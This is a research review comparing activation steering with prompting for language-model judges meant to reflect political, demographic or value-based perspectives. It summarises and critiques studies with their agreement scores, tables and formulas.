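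Too much agreement can also be a failure. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama2-13B personas modelled on the people who had labelled two datasets. The personas listed attributes such as gender, ethnicity and nationality. Six people had labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech, and eight had labelled about 4,000 conversations with chatbots for abuse.

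The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa, 0 and 1, but works for more than two raters. Agreement among people was only 0.35 on the tweets and 0.65 on the conversations. With individual personas and no randomness in its output, the model's agreement was 0.81 and 0.91. Adding randomness lowered these figures to 0.58 and 0.60, but random variation doesn't represent different points of view. The paper says the model's agreement was higher than people's at every level of randomness, although 0.60 is slightly below the 0.65 for people on the conversations.

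Sarumi and colleagues also tested how much the labels depended on who gave them. They trained classifiers to predict each person's or persona's labels, some from the text alone and some with added information about the labeller. The added information raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 68.6 to 77.6 on the human labels for the tweets, but lowered it from 72.2 to 69.4 on the model's labels. The personas evidently had little effect on the labels, which supports the researchers' view that the model drifted toward an aggregate opinion.

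They also argue that the model used some attributes and ignored others. When they matched each of the eight people who had labelled the conversations to the most similar persona, seven matched "Olivia", a white British woman, and one matched "Sophia", a white woman from the UK. But several personas had almost the same description apart from their names, and all eight personas gave very similar labels. Tiny differences could therefore have decided the matches, so they are weak evidence about particular attributes.

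This study compares the model with people, so it tests fidelity as well as diversity, but it covers only one old model. The comparison is more reliable for the conversations than for the tweets, because the tweet prompt also asked about hate "towards Brexit", while the original task was about hate speech.

### Agreement with the people described

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) directly tests how faithfully models hold an assigned political affiliation. It uses data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For each of these ratings, the researchers gave a model the person's political affiliation, any available demographic details and the same headline, and asked it for a rating.

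People rated headlines from their own side about 0.50 points higher than headlines from the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 9B and almost zero for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5.2 came close to the human gap but was harsher on partisan headlines. It rated headlines from the person's own side 0.97 points below neutral ones and headlines from the other side 1.40 points below, while people rated them 0.70 and 1.20 points below. A model could also match the average gap and still rate individual headlines differently from people.

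Some participants also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline's accuracy. After setting aside the variation due to other factors, the label's presence explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 17% in Llama's. The label affected the small Llama model's ratings far too strongly compared with people's, while the headline's politics did not affect them.

In this task, imitating people faithfully also conflicts with judging well. Ratings of a headline's accuracy shouldn't depend on the rater's politics, but the people's ratings did, and a judge that imitates them will reproduce this partisan bias. A developer who wants a judge to evaluate policy arguments from a conservative perspective may not want it to evaluate facts that way, and the prompt should make that distinction.

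Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open models with much more detailed human data, although they studied demographic groups rather than ideologies. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. The human data contained 43,402 ratings from 971 people. The researchers compared the whole distribution of ratings instead of the average, because people in one group often disagree. If p is the judge's distribution and q the group's, their similarity score is

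s = 1 − (1/4) Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of ratings at or below k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to 4. A score of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that all the ratings are at opposite ends of the scale.

In one example, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that swears about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two men gave it a 2 for offensiveness and two gave it a 3. Two women gave it a 1, one a 3 and one a 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagree with each other much more. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on 1, 13% on 2, 2% on 3 and 1% on 4. For ratings 1 to 4, the cumulative shares are 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1 for the model and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The differences add up to 1.30, so s = 1 − 1.30/4 = 0.675.

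Without a profile, the model had put 52% of its probability on a rating of 4, and its similarity to the women's ratings was about 0.64. The profile therefore counts as a slight improvement, even though with it the model put almost no probability on the rating from the woman who found the comment very offensive.

Without a profile, the judges' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile improved the match in 10 of 11 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind that developers normally use as judges, adding a profile improved the match in five, left it unchanged in two and worsened it in five. In these models, profiles improved the match for White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but worsened it for women, Asian people, Black people and people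 with graduate degrees.

Assigned profiles reduced similarity to people's ratings most on offensiveness. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black people's ratings by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from their ratings. For the profile of a Black woman, the drop was 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall, but profiles didn't improve the match any more than in smaller models.

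To see why profiles failed, Occhipinti and colleagues compared two shifts in the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, "real" is how far a group's average is from everyone's, and "prompted" is how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models' average.

| Group | Offensiveness: real / prompted | Politeness: real / prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 / +0.080 | +0.028 / +0.003 |
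| Asian | −0.003 / +0.010 | −0.027 / +0.029 |
| White | −0.018 / −0.026 | −0.001 / +0.051 |
| Women | +0.003 / +0.039 | +0.001 / +0.009 |
| Men | +0.006 / −0.004 | +0.005 / +0.020 |

On offensiveness, the profiles for Black and White people moved ratings in the right direction, but about one and a half times as far as the real difference. The profile for women created a difference where there was almost none. On politeness, the profile for Asian people moved ratings in the wrong direction.

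The researchers conclude that profiles activate stereotypes. The offensiveness results fit that conclusion, but the models' starting ratings also matter. The models rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so nearly any upward shift improved the match. Only 5 of 11 profiles shifted politeness ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. On offensiveness, upward shifts generally took the models further from people's ratings, so even a shift in the right direction could worsen the match.

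A judge's fidelity can improve because a general error was corrected rather than because the judge adopted the assigned perspective. Giving the judge the wrong group's profile would be a useful control. If a profile for men improves the match with women's ratings as much as a profile for women does, the improvement does not come from the perspective. The same control would work for a steered judge, using the vector for the opposite ideology.

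### Following a long description of someone's values

A label such as "conservative" or "woman" leaves the model to infer what the person thinks. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that state the person's values explicitly. They turned real people's responses to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, into profiles of about 200 statements each, and added four statements about style, such as a preference for detailed or warm answers. Given a profile, a model then had to choose which of two answers the user would prefer.

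One question was "Should I believe in God?" The better answer for a user whose profile included "God is not important in my life" was the one that allowed for secular sources of meaning. GPT-4o wrote the answers in different styles so that the researchers could vary values and style separately. Combining 288 profiles with 24 questions and 24 pairs of answers per question gave 165,888 comparisons.

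With no information about the user, accuracy was 42%, somewhat below chance. With the full profile, the best result was just under 75%. The table shows how often the four general-purpose judges chose correctly on pairs that varied in length, confidence or reading difficulty. Accuracy was about three points lower for pairs that varied in warmth.

| Judge | Style only | Values and style, no priority | Values first | Values first, with written reasoning |
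|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.5 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.6 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 54.5 |

Telling the judge to put values before style made little difference by itself. Asking it to reason first helped GPT-4.1-Mini considerably but made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Two reward models did no better, scoring about 56% and 62% when told to put values first.

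When the prompt contained only the relevant facts about the user, accuracy was over 99%. It was this high partly because the researchers kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly with such a prompt. Still, the result suggests that the judges' main difficulty was finding the relevant statement among 200 others.

Prompted judges can also favour style over the user's values. When one answer matched the user's values, the other matched the preferred style, and the prompt set no priority, the six models chose the style match about 66% of the time and the values match about 34%, an average gap of 32.8 percentage points. The pattern remained when the prompt had only four statements of each kind, so the length of the value profile doesn't explain it.

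The conflict accounts for only part of the errors, because it arises in just one of the six types of pair. A judge that followed style in 66% of these conflicts and made no other mistakes would be 89% accurate, well above GPT-4.1-Mini's 66.4%.

The judges' own leanings may also interfere. Without a profile, they tended to prefer answers that gave little importance to God, national pride and authority. When given a profile, they were 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. This small difference suggests that these leanings are a minor obstacle compared with the length of the profile.

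*EVALUESTEER* measures how well a judge follows a stated profile, which is close to fidelity but not the same. The survey respondents never chose between the answers, so the researchers had to infer the correct choice from their survey responses. People don't always fit such inferences. One respondent agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, but didn't want homosexual neighbours. Either view alone would be a poor guide to that person's choice between two answers about gay rights.

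### The case for written instructions

Despite these failures, prompting has practical advantages. It works on commercial models that outsiders can't steer, and it lets users spell out principles in detail. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the judge, ranking answers according to a 75-clause constitution drawn from the views of about 1,000 Americans. Each ranking applied one clause to one question, so the judge didn't have to find the relevant principle in a long list. The researchers collected five rankings for each question and shuffled the answers each time.

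Prompted judges can also apply written principles roughly as people do. In *Reflect* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated answers against constitutions of ten and twelve principles, with examples to calibrate its ratings. Its judgments were reasonably consistent with those of 50 people recruited to evaluate answers. This is evidence that the judge and people agree on how to apply a stated rule, but not that a judge can faithfully represent a political group's views.

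Written principles can include exceptions. The conservative readers in the first section's invented example wanted stricter border enforcement but more visas for farm workers. A prompt can state both positions in one sentence, whereas a single steering vector for "strict on immigration" could push both verdicts the same way. Anyone can also read the sentence, object to it and propose a change. But they can't tell from reading a prompt how much it affects the judge's verdicts, as the weak effect of "values first" shows.

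These results suggest that steering should be compared with a well-prompted judge, since one prompted with a vague label or a list of 200 statements would be too easy to beat. A fair comparison would give the prompted judge a short statement of the principles relevant to each question, and let it reason first if that improves its verdicts. It would test prompting on both the open model that the researchers steer, to isolate the effect of the method, and a stronger commercial model, because a developer who doesn't need access to activations could use that instead.

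## Adjusting judges from the inside in labelling and reward tasks

No published experiment appears to have steered a judge toward an ideology or value system and tested whether it matches the verdicts of people who hold that perspective better than a prompted judge does. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) and *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compare steering with prompting on values, but they score written responses rather than a judge's verdicts. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) compares the two methods on judges, but it targets their bias toward their own text. Three of its four steering vectors corrected 97% of the biased votes, while a prompt reminding the judge of the bias corrected none. However, the same vectors did not reliably preserve votes that were already correct.

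The experiments nearest to the missing one intervene inside a model while it labels political texts or compares two answers.

### Steering a model that labels political statements

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered three open models in a labelling task, using Kim and colleagues' method with probes trained on lawmakers' voting scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress, on six issues such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. The steered models then had to label each statement as leaning liberal or conservative.

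Steering 32 attention heads to the left made Llama-2-7B label most statements conservative, and steering them to the right made it label most statements liberal. Zhang (2026), in a thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, interprets this as a shift in the model's centre, because a reader further left has more of the political spectrum to their right. If so, the vector changed the judge's standpoint, as a perspective vector should.

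The other two models were less regular. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative value means that leftward steering produced more conservative labels.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
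| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, leftward steering usually produced more liberal labels. Zhang suggests that this model represents its own ideology and the slant it detects in a text on the same axis. The vector would then make the statement look more liberal without changing the model's own standpoint, which is a risk with any direction that merely detects slant. But the sign of the effect also changes with the number of heads steered, in both Qwen and Llama-3.1, so the difference between the models can't be a fixed property of each.

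The signs of the correlations depend on an assumption about the coding. Zhang says liberal labels count as +2 and conservative ones as −2, which would make the Llama-2 correlations positive. This report instead follows Zhang's explanation of the table and a diagram of Llama-2's labels, which agree with each other if the coding was reversed.

The correlations are also a poor measure of the size of the effect, because each is calculated from seven averages, one per steering strength. If the average label rose from 0 to 0.06 in equal steps, the correlation would be 1. The diagram shows a large effect for Llama-2, perhaps too large. The statements came from lawmakers across the political spectrum, so a judge that calls most of them conservative has largely stopped telling them apart. A progressive reader would still recognise many of the Democrats' statements as liberal. Zhang reports no human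 labels for the statements and no comparison with random vectors or persona prompts on this task.

Zhang also tested steering vectors combined with a persona prompt. When told to answer "as a liberal", all three models chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at practically every steering strength. Zhang suggests that the prompt may already push the activations so far that the vector adds little. Training that makes models favour socially acceptable answers could also explain the result.

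Steering a scorer's character traits can also raise or lower its scores overall. In *Persona Matters*, three models each scored 4,500 simulated student answers under 15 persona settings. In gpt-oss-20b, steering away from an "evil" trait raised the average score by 0.233, and steering away from a "hallucinating" trait lowered it by 0.101. Within each model, the shift was similar for all types of student. It was larger on language-arts questions than on science questions with tight rubrics. Political verdicts rarely have tight rubrics, so a general shift could be a bigger problem there.

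### Correcting the label scores

In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) adjusted the scores the model gives to its possible labels, without changing its activations. When they asked Qwen-2.5-7B to classify tweets as left, centre or right, it labelled nearly all of them "left". Yet its activations for the three classes lay roughly in order along one direction. They concluded that the activations contained the information and that the error arose in the last step, from activations to labels.

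Their correction reads an activation h and computes two numbers from it:

s = v_s·h + b_s

g = ln(1 + exp(v_g·h + b_g))

The second formula keeps g from being negative. The two numbers then change the scores z for left (L), centre (C) and right (R):

ẑ_L = z_L − s − g/2

ẑ_C = z_C + μg

ẑ_R = z_R + μs − g/2

Training sets the vectors v_s and v_g, the constants b_s and b_g, and μ, which lies between 0 and 1. A positive s lowers the score for left and raises the score for right. It is simpler to think of g as a pull toward the centre than as the magnitude of the correction, because s has its own magnitude and shifts the labels even when g is 0. Xia and colleagues describe s as the direction of the correction and g as its magnitude.

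One of their tweets reads "Stronger border control is the only way to restore order." The unadjusted model labelled it left, and the corrected one labelled it right. With invented numbers, suppose the original scores are 2 for left, 0.5 for centre and 1 for right, which correspond to probabilities of 63%, 14% and 23%. Let s = 1, g = 0.4 and μ = 0.5. The new scores are

ẑ_L = 2 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

ẑ_C = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

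ẑ_R = 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3

The probabilities become 28%, 25% and 46%, so the label changes to right. With s = 0 and g = 1.6, the scores would be 1.2, 1.3 and 0.2, and the label would be centre. Because s and g depend on h, the correction differs from tweet to tweet, whereas a fixed vector added just before the output changes the scores of every text in the same way.

The test used MITweet, a dataset of tweets labelled on twelve topics, such as migration and military force. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so a judge that keeps giving the same label scores lower.

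| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B: accuracy / macro-F1 | Llama-3-8B: accuracy / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.9 / 36.6 | 47.0 / 37.4 |
| Prompt explaining the labels for each topic | 49.3 / 32.2 | 50.8 / 33.0 |
| Prompt with five examples per label | 48.9 / 37.9 | 54.4 / 37.0 |
| Corrected scores | 65.9 / 48.4 | 66.8 / 50.8 |

The correction raised accuracy by about 20 points over the plain prompt, and by 12 to 17 points over the better of the other two prompts. It also beat BERTweet, a smaller, fully fine-tuned model, for which the dataset's creators reported 62.5% accuracy.

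This comparison favours the correction, which learned from 20% of the labels on each topic, while the prompt with the most examples had 15. v_s and v_g each have as many coordinates as the activation, which makes about 8,200 trained numbers for Llama-3-8B, not the handful of parameters Xia and colleagues describe. The method therefore amounts to a small classifier fitted to the dataset. Xia and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same activations and labels, which would show whether the division into s and g contributes anything.

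Some of the gain probably comes from making "left" less likely overall. The average s was positive even for tweets the model had already correctly labelled left, so the correction pushed those toward the right too. A version that uses only constants and ignores the tweet would measure this part of the gain.

The results by topic also need checking. On the five topics where the plain prompt did worst with Llama-3, macro-F1 rose by 11 to 30 points. The starting scores have four decimals, yet all five gains are exact whole numbers of points, which would be very unlikely in measured results.

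Xia and colleagues present the method as a way to match individual annotators, whose politics may affect how they read a tweet, but their experiments don't test this. They report no separate results for different annotators, so the correction learned the dataset's labels rather than anyone's perspective. The task is also to identify a tweet's slant, and a conservative and a progressive could agree that a tweet is right-wing even if they disagree about whether it is any good. They also announce a comparison with activation steering but report no results from it, so the paper can't support the claim that adjusting the output is safer than changing the activations.

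### Turning labelled preferences into a criterion

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) does change a judge's activations, and it gets the change from examples of judging. Each example contains a prompt, one or two responses, a question such as which response better meets a criterion, and the correct verdict. The method has three steps:

1. Run the examples through the model, record what each attention head produces at the last token of the input, and average this over the examples.
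2. Choose the heads to change. Each head has a probability of being selected. The procedure tries random selections on labelled examples and raises the probabilities of heads in selections that judge well, for 600 rounds.
3. When the model judges a new response, insert the stored averages at the chosen heads and ask whether the response meets the criterion. The probability of "Yes" is the score.

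The examples no longer have to be in the prompt. Each activation is recorded just before the model gives a verdict, so the averages can represent how to judge as well as what a conservative or progressive text looks like. If the examples contain as many "Yes" as "No" verdicts, or as many A's as B's, the answers themselves should largely cancel out.

The researchers tested the method on two open models that read both text and images. RewardBench contains pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning, and a multimodal version adds images. The researchers also built PreferenceHack, in which they made the wrong answer more attractive by lengthening it, turning it into a list or giving it a positive tone. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the right answer, first when prompted without examples, then when prompted with eight, then with its activations changed.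 The last three rows cover the text-only parts of PreferenceHack.

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 57.9 / 50.7 / 68.8 | 72.0 / 74.6 / 77.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 48.0 / 51.6 / 53.8 | 66.9 / 66.0 / 69.3 |
| Wrong answer longer | 14.5 / 23.2 / 49.2 | 1.4 / 8.7 / 78.4 |
| Wrong answer as a list | 44.9 / 37.5 / 79.9 | 41.6 / 47.4 / 68.3 |
| Wrong answer more positive | 59.2 / 57.2 / 90.1 | 88.7 / 87.3 / 96.7 |

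The method beat both prompted judges in every row. On RewardBench, it used up to 130 examples per category, against eight in the prompt, but this explains only part of its lead. With 12 examples, Qwen with the method still scored 76.1%, which was higher than the 73.6% it reached after fine-tuning on 130 but only 1.5 points above the eight-example prompt. A prompted GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 87.6%.

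The large gains on PreferenceHack are harder to interpret. In the length test, the wrong answer is always the lengthened one, in both the training and test examples. A judge could therefore do well by learning to prefer shorter answers, without checking the facts. A better test would include pairs where the right answer is longer. The baselines also don't include a judge told to ignore length.

According to the researchers, the method works best when a few examples can define the criterion, as in safety, and less well in broad fields such as mathematics. Their results are mixed. Changing the activations greatly improved safety verdicts on the multimodal benchmark, but on the text-only benchmark it improved safety by only about 2 points over the plain prompt, compared with 8 to 16 points for reasoning. It is therefore unclear whether the method would suit a broad criterion such as "judge as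 a conservative would".

### What a group's values would require

To apply this to a political group, researchers would need the group's own verdicts on pairs of answers. Conservatives and progressives should choose differently on most of the pairs, since a judge can't learn a perspective from examples on which everyone agrees. The answers each group prefers should also have the same average length and formality. If conservative readers chose the shorter answer in most of the examples, the activations might represent brevity rather than a conservative perspective.

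The researchers would compute one set of activations from the conservatives' verdicts and another from the progressives', then test both on topics absent from the examples. A judge steered with one group's set should match that group's verdicts better than a judge steered with the other set. This is the wrong-group control from the previous section. One prompted judge should receive the same examples, and another should receive a short statement of the group's principles. Some pairs should differ only in factual accuracy, and on these the steered judge should give the same verdict with either set.

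Existing data meet some of these requirements. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses POPQUORN, a collection of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people that includes ratings of offensiveness and politeness. The paper compares annotators by gender, age and education, and finds the largest differences between age groups. Researchers could use the same ratings to test steering toward a demographic group's verdicts, though not toward an ideology.

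PRISM, another dataset, records which model responses a diverse set of people preferred. Ghate and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which values or tastes in style led to each choice. This matters less for a method that learns from choices than for a prompt that has to state the values. But without this information, it's harder to tell whether the judge has learned a group's values or its taste in style.

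Examples that record only the majority's choice also hide disagreement within a group. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) trains text-dependent changes to a judge's activations so that its scores match the whole distribution of human ratings. Training such a method separately on conservatives' and progressives' ratings would let the judge learn how divided each group is, if enough members of each group had rated the same texts.

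## Steering compared with prompting on questionnaires and written answers

Several studies outside judging have compared steering and prompting on the same model, mostly by having it answer a questionnaire or write a text. A questionnaire answer resembles a verdict in that the model picks a number or an option, but the model is describing itself instead of evaluating someone else's text. Written answers are less like verdicts, which may be a single token, and steering can disturb written answers more as they get longer.

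### Dispositions and identities

Whether steering or prompting works better depends on what the model is supposed to become. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared the two methods on 50 such targets with Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the model with "You are" followed by a description. To steer it, they built a persona vector for each target and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers showed the target on a scale from 0 to 100.

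| Target | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits (e.g. extraversion) | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours (e.g. deception) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes (e.g. pirates, vegan advocates) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (e.g. Marie Curie) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. For example, a vector can make a model more sociable, but a vector for "Marie Curie" doesn't make it mention radium.

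An ideology is partly a disposition, such as giving more weight to order or to equality, but it also involves knowing what its holders think about particular questions. In the first section's invented example, a general leaning toward strictness would lead to the wrong answer on visas for farm workers. Steering lost to prompting by more than 20 points on the archetypes, which include vegan advocates and religious people. These resemble a political group more than Marie Curie does.

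A judge needs less knowledge than a writer, because the answers it reads already contain facts and arguments and it only has to recognise which one the group would prefer. The gap between steering and prompting is therefore probably smaller for judges than the large gap for public figures. A developer could check this by comparing steered and prompted judges on questions where a general disposition predicts the group's view and on questions where it doesn't. If Bas and Novak are right, the steered judge should do worse mainly on the second kind.

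Their evidence for the distinction is mixed. When they varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, archetypes reached some of the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. The table shows the opposite order, so a poor choice of strength may partly explain the archetypes' low average. The comparison also lacks scores for the unsteered model. These matter because models already score high on traits such as agreeableness before steering, as Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*.

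Bas and Novak also looked for a way to predict which targets would respond to steering. The gap between the encouraging and discouraging examples did not predict this (its correlation with the trait score was −0.05). Braun had found that separation does predict success, but unlike Bas and Novak, he divided the gap by the spread of the examples.

### When the prompt already describes a character

A judge's prompt usually contains a role, such as "impartial evaluator", and often a rubric. Such text might override a steering vector. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, saw this happen with personality.

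Researchers had Llama 3.3 70B complete a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then used linear regression to find directions in the model's activations that predicted the characters' scores on the Big Five traits. To steer the model, they added the extraversion direction to its activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer. The model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half typical of extraverts ("I make friends easily") and half of introverts ("I don't talk a lot"). With the best version of the direction, its choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted statements as the steering strength rose from −0.4 to 0.4. Beyond that range, it produced gibberish. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements at every strength.

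Frising and Balcells suggest that instructions in words take priority over changes to activations. But the model may simply have been so sure of its choice that the vector couldn't change it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up:

log odds of the persona's answer = aα + b + γNᵏ

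Here α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, and a, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. The researchers tested the formula by showing Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, such as a psychopath's, and then asking whether it would make statements typical of that persona. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. When the prompt contained many examples, the model nearly always gave the persona's answer, regardless of steering strength.

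Suppose steering can change the log odds of an extraverted choice by up to 3 in either direction. If the log odds start at 0, steering can move the probability of that choice anywhere from 5% to 95%. If a description adds 6, steering toward introversion still leaves the log odds at 3 and the probability at 95%. The vector changes the log odds as much as before, but the extraverted choice remains much more likely. The same ceiling could explain why steering had so little effect on Zhang's models once they had a liberal persona.

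Frising and Balcells tested only one kind of description and recorded only the chosen statements, so their result fits both explanations. Measuring the probabilities of the statements would help distinguish between the explanations. Combining a description of an introvert with steering toward introversion or extraversion would show whether the prompt outweighs steering in both directions.

For a judge, the steering strength should be set with the complete judging prompt in place. An instruction to be neutral may work against a political vector, so a strength that changed verdicts without the instruction may not change any with it. The scoring criteria may also affect how much steering shifts the scores. In *Persona Matters*, the steered scorers' shifts were 2.5 to 3 times as large on language-arts questions as on science questions. The type of model made a larger difference. Scores from a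 mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token, shifted about six times as much as scores from the other two models.

### Moving one value without moving the others

A political perspective gives some values more weight relative to others, so a method that raises or lowers all of them together won't reproduce it. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) tested six open models on a questionnaire that 1,282 Norwegians had also answered. The questionnaire scores each of the five moral foundations from 6 to 36. Only Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed two control questions that check whether a respondent is paying attention.

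One prompt described a person who cares most about preventing suffering and treating people fairly, and another described a person who values loyalty, respect for institutions and tradition. To measure the prompts' effect, Andersen and Dichas added up how much higher the loyalty, authority and sanctity scores were with the traditional persona and how much higher the care and fairness scores were with the caring one. The prompts worked well, producing a contrast of 32.6 points for Gemma, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B.

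They built steering vectors for the same two outlooks, each from a single pair of sentences, and added them at layer 15 with a strength of 5. The table gives Gemma's scores.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Vector for care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Vector for loyalty, authority and sanctity | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
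| Average Norwegian | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The caring vector gave care and fairness scores 10.8 points higher on average than the traditional vector did, but it also gave loyalty, authority and sanctity scores 8.7 points higher. The difference between these two increases is only about 2 points, compared with 32.6 points with prompts. Each vector lowered scores for the foundations it was meant to raise. In the two Qwen models, steering mostly erased the differences between foundations.

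Prompting clearly outperformed steering, but the steering vectors were crude. Each came from one pair of sentences, which can differ in tone, length and topic as well as in values, and the steering strength was chosen from tests on a model that failed the control questions. Yu and colleagues used about 200 scenarios per moral foundation and chose the best layer for each model, and they could steer almost every foundation in the intended direction. Andersen and Dichas's result is therefore better evidence against crude vectors than against steering in general.

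They also tested whether a model could match the average Norwegian. If x is the model's five scores, μ the Norwegian average and Σ the covariance matrix of the Norwegians' scores, the distance is

d² = (x − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The distance measure gives less weight to a deviation if people often differ from one another in the same way. Prompting with a short description of an ordinary Norwegian with moderate moral views reduced the distance from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma, from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B, and from 11.59 to 2.69 for Qwen3-8B. Steering usually increased the distance, in Qwen3-14B from 9.0 to as much as 38.4.

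In the one clear exception, a vector meant to push Gemma away from loyalty reduced its distance to the Norwegian mean from 5.42 to 1.87. Yet its loyalty score rose slightly, and most of the improvement came from lower scores for care and fairness, which Gemma had rated too highly. A judge could likewise come closer to a group's average verdicts without applying the group's values. The measure also favors average answers. With five foundations, an individual Norwegian's distance averages 5 by construction, so a model at 2 is closer to the mean than a typical respondent is.

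### Selecting the values that matter

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested steering more fairly. They took 152 varied profiles of 19 Schwartz values from a representative survey of Americans and had Llama-3.1-8B write advice on dilemmas in which values conflict. A classifier identified the values relevant to each dilemma, and the two that mattered most to the user became the targets. The prompt named and defined these two values and also named relevant values that the user considered less important. Steering added the vectors for the two target values. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly the advice expressed each value, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile.

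| Method | Correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.131 |
| Demographics, including political affiliation | 0.133 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 |
| Steering | 0.336 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 |
| Steering and prompt with selected values | 0.478 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt with selected values | 0.522 |

The prompt with selected values beat steering by a small margin, perhaps partly because it also told the model which values to play down. Selecting the relevant values mattered more than the choice between prompting and steering. Listing only those values raised the correlation by 0.08 over listing all 19, which agrees with Ghate and colleagues' finding that judges struggle with long profiles. Political affiliation and other demographics barely helped, so a label like "conservative" may give a model little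 information about an individual's values.

Steering alone raised the correlation by 0.205 and the prompt alone by 0.241. Together they raised it by 0.347, or 78% of the sum of their separate effects, so those effects overlapped only partly. Unlike in the personality study, adding steering to the prompt still produced a sizable gain, of 0.106.

All methods did worst for users who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the models' cautious and caring defaults. The automated rater may also give larger gains than people would. In a check with human readers, who didn't see steered answers, the prompt raised the perceived emphasis on the target values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale.

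A judge could use the same selection procedure. It would have to choose the vectors from the question alone, as the classifier did, so that it is steered toward the same values when scoring both candidate answers. The study doesn't show whether vectors built from contrasting pieces of advice would also make a judge prefer advice that expresses those values.

### Matching the size of a human effect

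Because steering strength is a number, a developer can adjust it until the effect is as large as it is in people. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tested this with a standard method from psychology. Researchers induce a feeling by asking people to write about an experience, such as a time when they felt grateful or had no control, and then give them a questionnaire.

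Llama-3.1-8B answered as 100 real people, each described in about 2,000 words. In the prompted version, the model first wrote about the experience. In the steered version, Fan replaced this writing step with a vector added at layers 16 to 18. The vectors were mean differences computed from about 500 texts per topic that people had written in the original experiment.

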